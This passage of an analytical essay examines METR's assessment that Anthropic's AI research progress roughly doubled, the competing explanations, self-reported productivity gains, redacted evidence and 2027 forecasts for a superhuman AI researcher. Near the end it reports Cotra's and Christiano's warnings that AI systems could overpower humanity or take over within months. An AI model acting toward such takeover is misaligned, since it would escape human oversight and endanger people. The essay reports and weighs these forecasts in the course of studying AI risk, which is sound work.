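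The ratio depends on a point representing the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. METR also put its finding in calendar time, saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This version is easier to grasp, but it has the same dependence because it still compares a gain low on the scale with a gain higher up. If ten points near the top represent less real improvement than ten points near the bottom, the speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

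An index could also understate progress if it were built from scores like those in mathematics. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's point that growth in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

Anthropic's AECI scores rose along one straight line and then along a steeper one, which is also not exponential growth. If the scores were converted into task lengths, a line 1.9 times as steep would cut the doubling time from seven months to 3.7, so growth would still be exponential, but faster. It would be superexponential in the longer run only if the line kept getting steeper.

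### A bend, a jump or a company catching up

Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in these scores to the size of Claude Mythos's training run, which was much bigger than those of earlier models. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4. In the example above, if the jump accounted for 5 of the 19 points, the remaining 14 would be 1.4 times the old pace.

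Mowshowitz accepts that the public models fit a single step at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he argues that the internal models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. Mowshowitz's argument can be tested when Anthropic releases the internal models, but Shlegeris's can't be tested without the unpublished evidence.

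The earlier trend probably contains jumps from bigger training runs too, so subtracting only the latest one makes the new pace look slower than it would in a like-for-like comparison. Ord's 1.4 is more convincing if the increase in training size for Mythos was unusually large compared with earlier increases.

Another explanation, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best models in the industry gain 15 points a year, and a company that has been improving at the same rate is 10 points behind them. If it closes the gap in one year, it gains 25 points, or 1.7 times its old pace, although the best models have not improved any faster. After that, catching up can no longer add to its pace.

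A reader of Todd's newsletter noticed that Mythos seemed to be on trend on one index and well ahead of trend on Anthropic's. Another reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, but the first showed them converted to the ECI scale so that people could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos could therefore be well ahead of the trend for Anthropic's models and still be on trend for the industry.

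METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on METR's result, checked the catching-up explanation against public data and says he ended up convinced by the result. According to Rodriguez, METR also varied its statistical methods, the benchmarks and the set of models, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. This makes a statistical accident unlikely, but it can't rule out catching up, because a company that is catching up will show a steeper line under every method.

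OpenAI's figures are the best evidence for the sceptics. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI assistance alone could double the pace of progress, one would expect a larger speed-up there. Anthropic may use AI better, or the two companies' measures may differ more than they seem, but a forecaster who expects the whole industry to move at Anthropic's new pace has to explain why OpenAI sped up less.

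These interpretations fit much of the same record but lead to very different forecasts. The table shows the progress Anthropic would make from October 2026 to October 2027 under each interpretation, with the pace before October 2025 set to 1.

| Reading of the AECI | What happens next | Progress by October 2027, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was only catching up | The old pace returns | 1.0 |
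| A jump at Mythos and a modest bend | The pace stays at 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One bend in October 2025 | The pace stays at 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The first of many accelerations | Each two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last | No limit |

The last row follows a sequence that Rodriguez uses to illustrate a speed-up that keeps growing. Two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving never stopped, these periods would add up to two years, so a sequence that began in October 2025 would reach infinite progress in October 2027. This is the hyperbolic growth of Chalmers's speed explosion. One year of faster progress can't show that the halving has begun, because it is only the first period in the sequence.

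### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute is not the cause. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before, so it can help explain the earlier pace of progress but not the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can account for how long it has lasted.

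Progress sped up around the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours, which suggests that AI contributed. One researcher told METR that staff were finding promising directions simply because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. But METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The year's average pace therefore reflects several causes, and the 80 percent figure applies only to the end of the year.

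Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this, because companies can also spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents. Spending on agents makes the cause hard to determine, since it is both an input and a use of AI. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees each use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. At $20,000 a day, a thousand such employees would use about $5 billion worth in 250 working days. If progress has sped up because companies are buying this much AI labour, it will speed up further only if they buy more or the labour gets better or cheaper.

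Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

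The poll result of 12 and the doubled pace could both be right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. But the poll result doesn't confirm that the pace doubled, because it would fit a pace 1.4 times the old one equally well if AI helped with a third of the work.

Researchers had doubted such self-reports for months. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if taken literally, would mean Anthropic valued keeping its AI no more than having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

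Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a smaller gain in the value of their work. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Another year of growth at the 2025–2026 rate would give 3.1 times. Forecasters extrapolate these workers' answers exponentially, but not all of the workers expect exponential growth.

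Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers do more than write code, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that, under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagreed with him.

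This evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The 80 percent figure is much less well supported, and METR describes it as highly uncertain.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and state where they depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its team disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen.

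Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the day the assessment came out. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

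That analysis matters for Anthropic, which has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's estimate from Anthropic's private numbers was 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's confidence interval, so noise can determine whether a rule with a threshold of 2 is triggered.

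Anthropic has since gone further, stating in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Rodriguez notes that the company hasn't announced what it will do in response and has said only that it is evaluating the implications. The filing makes it harder to dismiss METR's finding as an outsider's misreading, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both rest on the same internal data.

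Critics also question how independent METR can be when its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. It disclosed that one co-author had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. These disclosures make deliberate bias less plausible, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the reasoning that led to 80 percent.

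The obvious remedy is for every company to publish the same measure of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved during pre-training, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If other companies published such figures, using the same text and the same tokens, outsiders could compare the companies' pre-training. The figures would not measure the effect of later training, which produces much of a model's skill at long tasks.

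### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project began by converting METR's result into a speed-up due to AI alone. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, which matches their figure of 1.7. Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If the pace of research rose only with the square root of labour, for example, it would take 2.9 times the labour. The speed-up also put actual progress five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

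They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that makes a company's human researchers obsolete, would arrive.

| Method | Quantity extrapolated | Curve assumed | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them | Straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much more productive people say AI makes them | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
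| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated to various degrees | Recent trend in the shares | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much each further point adds to research productivity | The gain per point grows in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI software that improves itself | Accelerating feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
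| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's speed-up | Feedback from growing automation | February 2027 (median) |

The forecast of 2027 depends on how far AI's research skills are from the target and, in several methods, on the feedback loop. It does not come from simply extending an exponential curve, since only one of the six methods assumes exponential growth, and that method gives the latest date.

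The research-taste method can show how much the dispute over METR's 1.9 matters. November 2026 to September 2027 is ten months, which at 1.9 times the old pace equals 19 months of progress at the old pace. At Ord's pace of 1.4, the same progress takes 13.6 months, so the date moves only to the end of December 2027. At 1.3 it moves to late January 2028, and at 3 it moves up to May 2027. Even if the critics of the AECI trend are largely right, this method would still give a date within about five months of the original. An error in the estimate of AI's present research taste, or of how much taste a SAR needs, could matter far more, and there is no established test for either.

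An obvious weakness of the labour-uplift method is its reliance on self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic. They also think that an exponential may be too cautious. The two versions of the uplift-per-point method differ in whether they assume AI was already helping a year ago. One accepts the self-reports, which imply that it was, and gives December 2027 for the arrival of a SAR. The other assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago, so the whole gain came within twelve months. This makes the trend steeper and brings the date forward to July 2027.

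Forecasts of automation levels depend heavily on the choice of curve because a share can't exceed 100 percent. Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from end to end earlier in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Suppose the share rose from 1 to 25 percent in six months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent in about March 2028, while a logistic curve reaches 90 percent by early February 2027. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even then, a company might need people for the few decisions that matter most, in which case AI would not yet be a SAR.

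Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if better software alone, without more chips, can keep progress accelerating. The model assumes this condition and provides no evidence for it, so it can estimate how long an intelligence explosion would last but not whether one will happen.

The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures under different assumptions, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI sped up progress by a factor of at least roughly 1.7 by November 2026. Among those futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. In the typical one, AI's research taste had reached that of a median researcher by September. Also requiring that the factor was only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because most of the selected futures had been accelerating more steeply than a rise from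 1.2 to 1.7.

In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, fewer than 4 percent of simulated futures had a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November. The AI Futures Project had published that forecast less than three months earlier. It wrote then that its dates had barely changed and that better evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

A surprise of this size can mean that an unlikely future happened, that the model was wrong, or that the measurement is too high. Suppose someone believed the 4 percent, and METR would report a speed-up this large 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading METR's findings, that person should think the speed-up only 25 percent likely to be real. Filtering the forecasts this way means treating the measurement as correct, without this calculation. A defender can reply that the 4 percent came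 from a model that had never been tested this way, so the surprise should lower confidence in the model more than in METR. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to trust the same model's date of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts would be. Most of them depend on METR's estimate, staff self-reports or Anthropic's automation figures, which all describe largely the same company over the same months. If Anthropic's year was unusual, several of the methods are wrong for the same reason.

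Eli Lifland and his colleagues all now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This forecast doesn't simply adopt any one of the dates above. Lifland's median had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a SAR before 2029. The group is less sure that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would match or beat the best human experts at virtually everything, will come before 2028.

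### "Within a year"

The most quoted statement about superintelligence itself came from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If AI goes through this feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity in a conflict. Mother Jones, which quotes her, also reports that she thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

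Cotra's "naively" means that she was describing what follows from extending the evidence without allowing for anything that might slow the loop, and her warning about weapons begins with "if". Quoting her statement as a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by November 2027 leaves out both conditions. The halving sequence, which goes to infinity in October 2027, shows how a naive calculation can reach a conclusion like hers, though her own reasoning may have been different.

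Kokotajlo was more direct, writing that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". This is a forecast of when rapid self-improvement will start.

Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He also thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These are forecasts of catastrophe, which an AI system could cause without being better than the best humans at virtually everything. They still differ from Christiano's view in 2021 that a gradual transition was more likely, because a takeover within a year would leave no time for one.

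Others changed their views less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, said he had been badly wrong and now takes superintelligence within one to two years much more seriously. Shlegeris put the chance that companies build it within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz gives a SAR in 2027 slightly less than an even chance and thinks some people are overreacting, because small changes in how fast progress accelerates shift the date a lot. Mother Jones found that most people who fear extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

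### The forecasts, step by step

The table applies each step of the argument to METR's assessment and to the dates that forecasters drew from it.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name the quantity | Pass | METR uses the AECI, and the AI Futures Project names a quantity for each method. |
| Check the scale | Pass for the pace, fail for the level | An interval scale can support "1.9 times as fast" but not "twice as capable". Equal spacing on the AECI remains an assumption. |
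| Fit a curve | Open | A lasting bend, a jump at Mythos and catching up can each explain part of the record, and one year of data can't show continuing acceleration. |
| Set the threshold | Open for a SAR, fail for superintelligence | A SAR has a definition but no agreed test, and it could exist before AI surpasses the best humans in other fields. |
| Get from special skill to general ability | Open | The AECI covers well-specified tasks, while records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths. |
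| Show that growth feeds on itself | Open | AI probably speeds up Anthropic's research, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the loop can sustain an acceleration. |
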